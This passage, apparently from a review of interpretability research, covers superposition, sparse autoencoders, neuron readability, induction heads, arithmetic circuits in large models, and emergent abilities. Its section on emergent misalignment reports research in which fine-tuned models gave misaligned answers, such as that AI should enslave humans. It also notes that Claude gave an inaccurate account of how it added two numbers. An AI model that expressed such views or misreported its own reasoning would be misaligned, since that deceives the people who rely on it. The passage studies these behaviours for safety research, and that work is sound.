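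*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment with a language model whose weights were random. Some of the model's activity correlated with whether film reviews were positive, and a simple probe could classify the reviews better than chance. Random networks preserve some information about their input, so a successful probe doesn't show that training taught the network anything about sentiment. The paper also cites studies in which sparse autoencoders and circuit searches produced plausible explanations of random networks.

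Correcting for the number of tests would remove the weakest correlations. A better control is to run the whole analysis on randomised copies of the network and check whether the trained one gives a clearly stronger result. Twenty copies are enough for a basic test, because the probability that the trained network would give the strongest result by chance is at most 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

This control is less useful for ablations that measure accuracy, since a random network can't do the task even before anything is removed. It matters more for circuit searches that reward matching the network's own output, because a random network still produces outputs to match. A related problem appeared in Drori's nonsense task, where pruning found a working circuit for something the model had never learned.

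Even a perfect control can't identify the mechanism if several explanations fit equally well. When a network has two independent ways to produce an answer, a search for the smallest sufficient circuit may return either one, and repeating the search on more data won't single out one as the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit and trying interventions that could distinguish between them.

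### What a single removal can establish

When the digit classifier described at the start lost one unit, its accuracy fell by 44.5 points, which is good evidence that the trained network relied on that unit's output. Finding out how much of the fall came from lost information would require repeating the experiment with the unit's output replaced by its mean activity or the best constant.

Without the unit, the network failed on most 1s, 4s, 7s and 9s. The unit may detect a feature these digits share, such as a vertical stroke, so the failures don't show that it recognises the digits themselves. To test this, researchers could erase the stroke from an image of a 7, set the unit's activity to its value on the complete image, and see whether the network answers 7 again. Activity taken from other digits with a similar stroke should then work too. For a claim about a circuit instead of one unit,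 researchers should also compare the circuit with random sets of the same size and with circuits for other tasks.

The unit whose removal lowered the score by only 1.4 points is harder to judge. It may do very little, or another unit may do the same work when it is removed. Testing all 435 pairs would reveal a single backup, but it could miss a group of three in which any one unit is enough, and there are 4,060 groups of three.

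## Whether superposition, found in small models, explains large ones

A researcher who silences neurons one at a time assumes that a single neuron is a sensible unit to study, but many neurons don't seem to be. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Much of the field attributed this to superposition, the suspected overlap of features in networks with too few dimensions to keep them apart. A toy model made this idea precise, and researchers soon applied tools based on it to the largest models. In October 2026, one of the people who found the original examples argued that everyone, including himself, had misread them.

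### More features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to squeeze a list of features through too few dimensions and then rebuild the list. If x is the list, the network computes

h = Wx

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature in the smaller space. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so the network reads a feature by measuring how far h points along that feature's direction. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and b is a list of adjustable constants. The researchers generate the features themselves, so they can see which ones the network stores and which overlap.

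The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension. Each feature is either on (1) or off (0), and is on with probability p, independently of the other. Take b = 0 and W = [1, −1], so that h = x₁ − x₂:

| x₁, x₂ | h | Output | Squared error | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | (1 − p)² |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | p(1 − p) |
| 0, 1 | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 | p(1 − p) |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 | p² |

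The scheme fails only when both features are on, so its expected error is 2p². A network that stores just the first feature, with W = [1, 0], is wrong by 1 whenever the second is on, so its expected error is p. Overlap therefore has the lower expected error when p is below 1/2. If each feature is on 1% of the time, its expected error is a fiftieth as large.

Sparsity matters because features that are rarely on are rarely on at the same time. The ReLU matters too, because without it, turning on the first feature would give the output (1, −1), the expected error would be 2p, and overlap would never help.

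Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to represent five features in two dimensions and found that the solution changed as the features became sparser. When all the features were usually on, the network stored the two most important and ignored the rest. With sparser features it stored four, as two opposite pairs, and with still sparser ones it stored all five, as a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon are 72° apart, so each feature leaks cos 72°, or about 0.31, of its signal into each of the two beside it. A negative bias b can cancel a leak of that size.

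When features are related, a network can also save room by merging them. Suppose the two features in the small example are on together with probability c. Setting both entries of W to 0.71 merges them, so that each output is (x₁ + x₂)/2. This is wrong only when exactly one feature is on, and the expected error is p − c, compared with 2c for overlap. Merging therefore has the lower error if, whenever one feature is on, the other is on more than a third of the time. A network short of room might do better with one coarse feature for "headlights and wheels" than with a neuron that responds to both headlights and cats.

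### From the toy model to sparse autoencoders

In the example with one dimension, it is easy to undo the overlap: a positive h means the first feature and a negative h means the second. A sparse autoencoder attempts the same thing with thousands of dimensions. Given a model's activity h, it computes

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

h′ = W₂f + b₂

training loss = |h − h′|² + λ × (sum of the entries of f)

The list f is much longer than h, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on activity, so training favours reconstructions that use only a few entries of f. If h is a sum of a few directions from a long list, the columns of W₂ should come to match those directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* proposed this method in 2023 for finding the features that superposition had hidden.

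Anthropic tried the method the same year on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An autoencoder with 4,096 features gave much more specific units, such as one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences. In 2024 Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model its customers were using. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers turned it up, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer.

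The toy model had shaped research on a production model within two years. The superposition hypothesis predicted the readable features, but they are weak evidence for it. An autoencoder would also find readable features in a network whose neurons were perfectly readable, and autoencoders have produced plausible features even from networks with random weights. Autoencoders also did worse than simpler classifiers on practical tasks, as described earlier.

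### Overlap as a cause of scaling laws

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used a version of the same toy model to explain why loss falls so regularly as models grow. They varied how strongly features overlapped. With little overlap, the network stored only the most common features. The loss came from the features it left out, and followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. When the network stored nearly all the features with heavy overlap, the loss was roughly proportional to 1/m for many different frequency patterns, where m is the number of dimensions.

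In a model of width m, a random direction of length 1 has m components whose squares add up to 1, so each square is 1/m on average. Its squared overlap with any other direction is also 1/m on average, so doubling the width halves this interference. Liu and colleagues found that several families of open language models fit this pattern.

The theory also comes close to one of the measured exponents. The number of parameters in a layer grows as m². If developers add layers in proportion to width, the total N grows as m³, so a loss term proportional to 1/m is proportional to N^(−0.33). Besiroglu and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.348. But the prediction depends on how depth grows. If the number of layers grew only as the square root of the width, the exponent would be 0.4. Width also can't explain the loss by itself. Kaplan and colleagues' 6-layer network had 4,288 dimensions and their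 48-layer network had 1,600, so the wider network should have had much less interference. Yet their losses were within 3% of each other.

### The founding examples, revisited

In 2019, Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, and Chris Olah found the original evidence for superposition, a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the structure the hypothesis requires. The neuron for cats and cars turned out to respond to a V shape they share, according to Newsroom America's report on the essay (2026).

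Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata blames weak tools and flaws in the architecture that made the later layers overflow. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that other researchers had since developed to help deep networks learn. By his assessment, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. This shouldn't have happened if a shortage of parameters had forced the network to mix unrelated things.

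He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger network had separate neurons for particular cars. This looks more like merging features than overlapping them, so the most direct test of the toy model's picture so far went against that picture, at least for images. Language may be different, because a language model has to store a vast number of facts that rarely come up, and overlap is most useful for rare features.

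Each neuron in a language model has two "poles", its positive and negative activity. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could explain only about 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the count as 5,203 of 307,000 neurons, each with a short explanation that captured more than half of the variance in its activity.

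On this account, most apparent mixtures come from what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect new, related patterns during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily think these patterns were unrelated.

The 90% is a preliminary estimate, and Cammarata warns that it depends on the choice of thresholds. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so counting weak activity lengthens the list of things a neuron responds to, though they are usually related. The figure also depends on what counts as one thing, such as whether similar idioms in two languages count as one or two. When Cammarata counted only strong activity in the small samples he examined more closely, about 97% of the neurons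 were not arbitrary mixtures. He thinks readers shouldn't rely much on any single score, and included one mainly because early reviewers wanted a rough number.

### What neurons do in language models

The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), makes a more measurable claim about Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which, like Mixtral, sends each token to a few of its many expert MLP blocks. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, which another model used to predict whether the neuron would fire. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Replacing a neuron's strong activity with activity simulated from its description repaired 73% of the damage from silencing the neuron, relative to the most that such a replacement could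 repair. The agents could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

The last two results are the most impressive because the description has to be specific. Random text is an easy comparison. A reader given the description "Colorado" could distinguish a passage about Denver from most random passages, but might not be able to distinguish it from one about Utah. A 2.9% rise in loss is not negligible. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, removing a third of a model's parameters would raise the loss by about as much.

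Sparse activity doesn't count against superposition either, since overlap works in the toy model only when features are sparse. It is better evidence that neurons are a practical unit of analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method, reporting that neurons represent a model's activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do. If so, researchers can trace circuits without first training an autoencoder.

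Another study from November 2026 bears more directly on superposition, because it examines what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that is active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel author John. In both cases, the neuron adds "John". In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. They read the outputs with the Jacobian lens, so they may have missed contributions that don't correspond to words.

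They also found that changing a model's answer about a fact usually required changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represented related concepts. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons without any of them representing an arbitrary mixture of concepts.

### Objections to the clean picture

Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, Newsroom America reports. Neel Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of ARC estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. His estimate doesn't necessarily conflict with Cammarata's 90%, because knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't tell us how billions of connections produce an answer. Cammarata says how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

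The choice of model may have helped. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee found that neurons in expert blocks were consistently less polysemantic than neurons in ordinary dense models, and that the gap widened as models used a smaller share of their experts. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) attributes this partly to the router in two mixture-of-experts models. The router sends similar tokens to the same expert, so a neuron there looks specialised because it receives little variety of input. The post had not yet tested this explanation on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, whose router depends less on the token itself.

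The same post measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons (37.9%), and the largest needed about 286,000 (21.5%). Even if every neuron had one clear function, explaining a single prediction would involve about 20 times as many neurons in the largest model as in the smallest. In another family, Granite, the number grew by a factor of only 1.4.

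testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used, because researchers most need explanations for unfamiliar situations. The post suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, on prompts meant to break a model's safety training, and on random patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. This seems a fair demand. A neuron could have one job in ordinary text and quite another in an attack.

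Whether a model's neurons are readable also doesn't determine whether it uses superposition. Suppose a network has two neurons and two features, and the first neuron carries the features' sum while the second carries their difference. Both neurons are polysemantic, but the features have perpendicular directions and don't overlap. Conversely, every neuron could be readable while features overlapped in the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons.

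Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects roughly this second arrangement in well-trained models that are short of room. The residual stream has to carry everything that later layers need, so compression is more useful there. If features overlapped in the neurons as well, there would be too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably take more room than the overlap saved. Linsefors also points out that a method for splitting a model's weights into working parts found fewer active parts in the MLP blocks than there were neurons, so unrelated parts would not have to share neurons.

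### A connection that only does harm

The best evidence for overlap in the residual stream comes from a minimal system. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Each input token i has a list of 256 numbers, eᵢ, that enters the stream, and each output token j has a list, uⱼ, that reads from it. The model has no normalization, so the direct effect of one on the other is simply

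virtual weight = eᵢ · uⱼ

There are about 16.8 million such pairs but only about 2.1 million numbers in the two sets of lists, so training can't set each virtual weight separately. Raising one useful weight can raise others by accident. Turner and colleagues call a useless or harmful virtual weight between interpretable parts an interference weight.

Their example is the capitalised word ACETYLCHOLINE, in which the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" is to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training text, so whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The example is convincing because it involves only tokens, so nobody had to decide which features the model has. Someone who thinks individual neurons are interpretable therefore can't blame the result on a bad autoencoder.

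To search for more, the researchers rewrote the whole model as 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. For the MLP block they used 4,096 features from a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts a block's output from its input. They scored weights in two ways. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they ablate the weight. Effectiveness is how much the weight changes the predictions, for better or worse:

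effectiveness = ½ × average of Varₚ(a)

Here a is the list of amounts the weight adds to each output token's score, and Varₚ is the variance of those amounts under the model's probabilities p. If a weight adds v to the score of a single token with probability p, the variance is v²p(1 − p), and the weight's effectiveness is half of that. A weight with v = 3 that favours a token with a one-in-a-million chance has an effectiveness of 0.0000045. A weight with v = 0.5 that favours a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.02, over 4,000 times as much. A model can therefore tolerate a large weight that favours a wrong token, because the weight has little effect when other paths make that token very unlikely.

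In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective ones were all helpful, while moderately effective ones were a mixture of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70% of all virtual weights raised the loss from about 3.3 by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Choosing which weights to remove by their raw size worked far worse. However, nearly half of the weights in a larger sample were helpful on average. Keeping 90% of the total benefit would take an estimated 2.4% of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, nearly three times as many numbers as the original model has. Interference is therefore real, but removing it didn't leave a model simple enough to understand. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of features would help more.

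The model was still improving when training stopped, so longer training might have weakened some harmful weights. But the crowding that causes them also occurs in larger models. Qwen3-32B has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens and 5,120 dimensions, or about 30 tokens per dimension, compared with 16 in the small transformer. Many of those tokens share features, so the ratio doesn't show how much harm the overlap does. Anthropic had already found that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku go unused across millions of tokens, but had no direct evidence that these weights were interference.

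### What to look for in a large model

These results are consistent if features overlap in the residual stream while most MLP neurons have related functions. The dispute is then mainly about the neurons. It would best be decided by finding a circuit in which several neurons with unrelated main functions jointly represent another feature, and a later part of the model reads that feature from the combination. Cammarata says this evidence is missing.

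Researchers could choose a fact or concept for which a large model has no dedicated neuron and find the combination of neurons that predicts it. They would then change only the pattern that carries the concept, leaving each neuron's main function intact as far as possible. If a later part of the model responds as though the concept had appeared or vanished, and the model's answer changes to match, the neurons store the concept together. Finding such circuits behind a large share of a model's knowledge would support superposition in neurons. But if the contributing neurons nearly always have related functions, as Shone and Dunlap found for the facts they traced, the evidence would support Cammarata.

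Failing to find such circuits would be weak evidence against them unless the same search could find one that researchers had planted in a model of similar size. Retraining a model with several random seeds may not be a reliable alternative. Arbitrary mixtures should differ between runs, but even in the toy model, the best pairs of features to overlap are those that seldom occur together, so the same unrelated pairs could appear in every run.

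## Whether large models reuse mechanisms found in small ones

Research on small networks is much more valuable if large models use the same mechanisms. The best-studied case is the induction head, an attention head that continues a repeated pattern.

### How an induction head works

Suppose the tokens A B appear somewhere in a text, and later A appears again. An induction head makes the model more likely to predict B. It relies on another head in an earlier layer:

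- A previous-token head copies information about each token to the next position. The position that holds B therefore also records that A came just before it.
- When the model reaches the second A, the induction head searches for an earlier position that came just after an A. It finds B, attends to it and raises B's probability.

The rule works for any A and B, including random tokens, but it can also cause mistakes. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of models on the opening of a Harry Potter book. When induction heads formed during training, the models got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

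Some of the same researchers had discovered the mechanism in 2021, in two-layer transformers without MLP blocks. Those models were simple enough for them to work out from the weights how the heads operate. A one-layer transformer can't have induction heads of this kind, because each one uses the output of a head in an earlier layer.

Olsson and colleagues then studied 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They measured learning from context as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed over the same period.

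To test whether the heads caused the improvement, the researchers changed the architecture so that each head could mix a position's key, which it uses to decide where to attend, with the previous one:

new keyⱼ = s × keyⱼ + (1 − s) × keyⱼ₋₁

where training sets s between 0 and 1. This does the job of the previous-token head, so one layer should be enough. One-layer models did then learn from context, and deeper models began to do so earlier.

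The strongest evidence came from ablations that silenced induction heads in small models. Models without MLP blocks lost almost all learning from context. Those with MLP blocks also lost a lot, but the heads' exact share was harder to determine. The researchers had no ablations for their largest models, so they relied mainly on timing, measured at as few as 15 points in training, and on examples such as a head that copied repeated text and also matched words between English, French and German. They rated the evidence that induction heads account for most learning from context as "strong, causal" in the smallest models and "medium, correlational" in large ones. They also warned that other kinds of cooperating heads might form at the same time, and that large models have more room for them.

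### Learning a task from examples

People also use "in-context learning" more narrowly, to mean a model's ability to perform a task on a new input after seeing a few examples of the task in its prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested this ability in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

They compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose activity represents the task itself. To find function vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's activity with its average on intact prompts for that task and measured how much this helped the model answer correctly.

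The top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function vector heads didn't overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by only 5–15% in the others. But function vector heads also tended to score fairly high as induction heads, so removing many induction heads could remove some that did both jobs. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated their ablations while sparing the top heads of the other kind. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little harm as removing random heads, though backup heads may have hidden part of the induction heads' role. Removing function vector heads still did a lot of harm. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

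On the older measure, the difference in loss between early and late tokens, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed with size. The two studies measured different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. But induction heads are probably not the main way large models learn tasks from examples, and a researcher who studied only the smallest model could easily have concluded that they were.

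Induction heads and function vector heads may still be related. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many function vector heads started out as induction heads, but Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They speculate that induction heads, the simpler mechanism, help models learn the more complex one. To test this, researchers could suppress induction heads during training and see whether function vector heads still form.

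### Addition in large language models

Small transformers trained on modular addition represent numbers as points on circles and add them by rotation. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for this method in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters trained on ordinary text. The models' accuracy at adding two numbers below 100 ranged from 77% to 98%.

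All three represent a number a as a combination of a straight line and several circles, which Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalized helix:

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The matrix C places these nine values in the residual stream. Each T is the period of one circle, which is the number of steps in a full turn. The circle with period 10 represents the last digit, so 36 and 59 sit at 6 and 9, and their sum, 95, sits at 5. The circle with period 100 gives every number below 100 its own position but puts neighbours very close together. The circles with shorter periods help to separate them, much as extra frequencies do in the small networks.

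In GPT-J, the researchers changed the first number in an addition problem and then restored the original number's activity, which raised the score of the original answer by 8.34. Using the fitted helix instead raised it by 7.21, while a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.09. To add the numbers, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, first bring both numbers to the last token. The MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

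Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use the clock algorithm, but they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices into one, which is where the clock differs from the pizza algorithm. Their results are strong evidence that large models use circles to add, but much weaker evidence that the models combine the circles as the clock does. The researchers also accept that the clock may be only one of several methods the models use, especially in Llama, where the helix for the sum had less influence on the answer.

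In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the model estimates the sum at roughly 92, while another finds that it ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude instead described the school method of carrying the one. The two paths fit the helix fairly well, because the line and the large circle give a rough size and the circle with period 10 gives an exact last digit. But the researchers traced connections between features and did not test for rotation, so the two models could still find the last digit in different ways.

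### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. Language models arrange the months on a circle, and given how small transformers do modular addition, it was natural to expect the model to move halfway round that circle instead.

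The paper's best evidence comes from patching. Copying the activity that represents the sum in "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February". This worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly on its own. Patching in the other direction, from a question about months into an addition problem, produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, over 60% of the time, and never a month. Even when Llama wrongly answered a question such as which month comes 20 months after October, patching often showed that it had computed the right sum, 30, and made its mistake in converting the sum to a month.

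Much of the addition takes place in 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer's MLP block. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other neurons in the block to zero lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups, and each group computes the sum on a circle with its own period. When the researchers silenced the two neurons that track whether a number is odd or even, the model became more likely to choose a month next to the right one.

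Like the small networks, Llama represents numbers on circles and adds on several circles at once. But it uses a different method for problems about months, probably because its training data was different. The small networks were trained only on modular addition, while Llama was trained on text full of ordinary sums. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* also suggests that limited parameters encourage a model to reuse mechanisms it already has.

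The explanation is still incomplete. Feucht and colleagues could change the model's answer by moving the sum around its circles only when they made the circles ten times larger than normal. They also didn't explain how the model converts 14 to February, and they studied only one model.

### Similar representations without a similar method

Finding the same pattern in two models doesn't show that both use it. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the vectors that represent number tokens in every language model examined, and in much older systems that only assign a vector to each word. The same periods appear in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text.

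The researchers then tested whether a linear probe could use these lists to tell which numbers share a last digit. They trained a transformer and an LSTM (an older recurrent design), each with about 300 million parameters, on the same text. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 on the transformer's lists and about 0 on the LSTM's, even though the LSTM's signal at period 10 was stronger.

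A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network represents each number below 100 by

A × (last digit) + B × (tens digit)

The strength of the signal at period 10 depends only on A. If A is 1 and B is 0.01, numbers with the same last digit lie close together and are easy to group. If A and B are both 1, the signal is just as strong, but 3, 12 and 21 are all represented by 3, so the last digit is lost.

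Pretrained models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters passed the probe test almost perfectly. This is good evidence that a useful representation of numbers carries over from small models to very large ones. It doesn't show that the models all add in the same way, because different models trained on similar text can learn similar representations.

### Comparing circuits across sizes and families

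Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared three sizes of Pythia, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with three sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion. The study counted how many attention heads had to be removed, starting with the most important, to do 80% of the possible damage to a task:

| Task | Pythia, smallest to largest | Qwen2.5, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|
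| Choosing the right name in a sentence | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Continuing a repeated random pattern | over 20, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Recalling facts known to every model in the family | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

Models from different families differ far more than models of different sizes within a family. Venkatesh attributes this to grouped query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses it and Pythia doesn't. If this is right, a large model can be easier to analyse than a small one of a different design.

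These numbers are evidence against the idea that circuits always spread out as models grow, but they don't establish the cause. The two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method, as Venkatesh acknowledges. Removing a shared set of keys and values disrupts every head that uses it, six or seven in these Qwen models, so the size of the intervention differs between the families. The paper is also inconsistent about the smallest Qwen model, which needs one removal for factual recall in the table but eight in the text.

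In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for both names and facts is in the first layer. Damage there could disrupt almost anything the model does later, so the head may not belong to a circuit for either task. Counting the heads a task depends on also doesn't show what those heads compute.

Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, tried to measure directly how similar circuits are across models. They report 52–82% similarity between circuits for modular arithmetic in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. In their table, the similarity between model families is 68–73%, and the 82% comes from comparing two sizes of Llama.

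Even the corrected figures are hard to believe. The paper measures similarity by dividing the number of connections two circuits share by the number found in either. The circuit in the smaller Llama has 3,412 connections and the one in the larger has 8,923, so the result can't exceed about 38% unless one connection may match several others. The method also leaves out attention heads, and the paper describes frequencies that correspond to the "divisors of 113", though 113 is prime. These percentages shouldn't count as evidence that the models share a mechanism.

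### What counts as the same mechanism

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which parts of two models can correspond:

- function: they do the same job;
- development: they form at a similar point in training;
- position: they sit in similar places, such as the middle layers;
- relation: they interact with other parts in the same way;
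- configuration: they occupy similar regions of the space of possible weights or activity.

Trott tested two of these on previous-token heads, which induction heads rely on. The test covered four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained with nine random seeds. The heads formed at nearly the same time in all the models, after about 2 billion tokens, though slightly earlier in larger ones. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variance in how strongly the best such head attended to the previous token. The layer in which the heads formed was much less consistent, even between models that differed only in their seed. However, even the largest model was small, and Trott identified the heads by where they attend, without testing what they contribute to predictions.

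Trott's account strictly requires only a shared function, which is a weak standard for an explanation. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that GPT-2 has a different kind of induction head. An earlier head finds the first A and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends one place further along. This produces the same behaviour as the usual version, but different information passes between the heads. Silencing the previous-token heads should disable the usual version and leave this one working, so someone who knew only that both models had induction heads would predict the wrong result for one of them.

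How closely a large model's mechanism needs to match a small model's depends on how the finding will be used. Predicting the large model's mistakes requires the intermediate steps to match, and Llama's method for months shows how easily they can differ. A much looser match is still useful for finding the right part of a large model to examine.

### A small model of misalignment

Safety researchers hope to reproduce dangerous behaviours in models small enough to analyse in detail. One example is emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads beyond what a model was trained on. "Emergent" here does not refer to abilities that appear with scale. In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave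 humans.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect in much smaller open models by training them on three sets of harmful advice, on medicine, finance and extreme sports. These models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and 99% of their answers were coherent, compared with 67% in an earlier open model trained on insecure code. The effect appeared in three model families and in models with as few as 500 million parameters.

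It also took only a tiny change to the weights. The researchers could produce it by changing a single weight matrix W:

new W = W + b × aᵀ

where a and b are lists of numbers. The added part measures how far the incoming activity points along a, and adds a matching amount of b to the output. Researchers can therefore record everything this change does on a given token as a single number.

In a companion paper, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, the same group made nine such changes to a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. They averaged the model's activity over misaligned answers, subtracted the average over aligned ones, and used the difference as a direction for misalignment. Ablating this direction removed much of the bad behaviour. Ablating it also worked in versions of the model with larger changes or training on different harmful advice. But all these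 versions started from the same model, which may already have had a direction for harmful answers that each kind of training strengthened.

Researchers first found emergent misalignment in a large model, but whether the mechanism is the same in large and small models is less certain. In 2025, OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o and found a "toxic persona" feature that strongly controlled the behaviour. A single direction therefore has a large influence on emergent misalignment in both Qwen and GPT-4o. Because each model has its own internal coordinates, researchers cannot simply take the direction found in Qwen and remove it from GPT-4o, but they can reuse the procedure for finding it.

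## Whether capabilities appear only at scale

A small network can help explain a capability of a large one only if it has that capability too. In 2022, many abilities seemed to be missing from small language models, which would have limited minimal systems to explaining more basic abilities. Researchers have since found that the size at which an ability appears depends heavily on how they score it, on random variation between training runs, and on the training data.

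### The dispute over sudden jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores on a task that requires such an ability stay near chance as models grow, then rise well above it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) gives the example of an arithmetic test on which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the answers right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

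The best of Wei and colleagues' dozens of examples is a test of whether a model understands a word in context. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected its design or training objective was the cause. But PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and no major change of design, beat chance. Wei and colleagues didn't claim that such thresholds are fixed. Gopher needed 280 billion parameters to do clearly better than guessing on MMLU, while Chinchilla needed only 70 billion.

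In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring creates most of these jumps. Suppose an answer has L digits and the model gets each one right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the probability that the whole answer is right is

accuracy = p^L

For answers with five digits, this gives:

| Probability that a digit is right | Probability that all five are right | Expected number of wrong digits |
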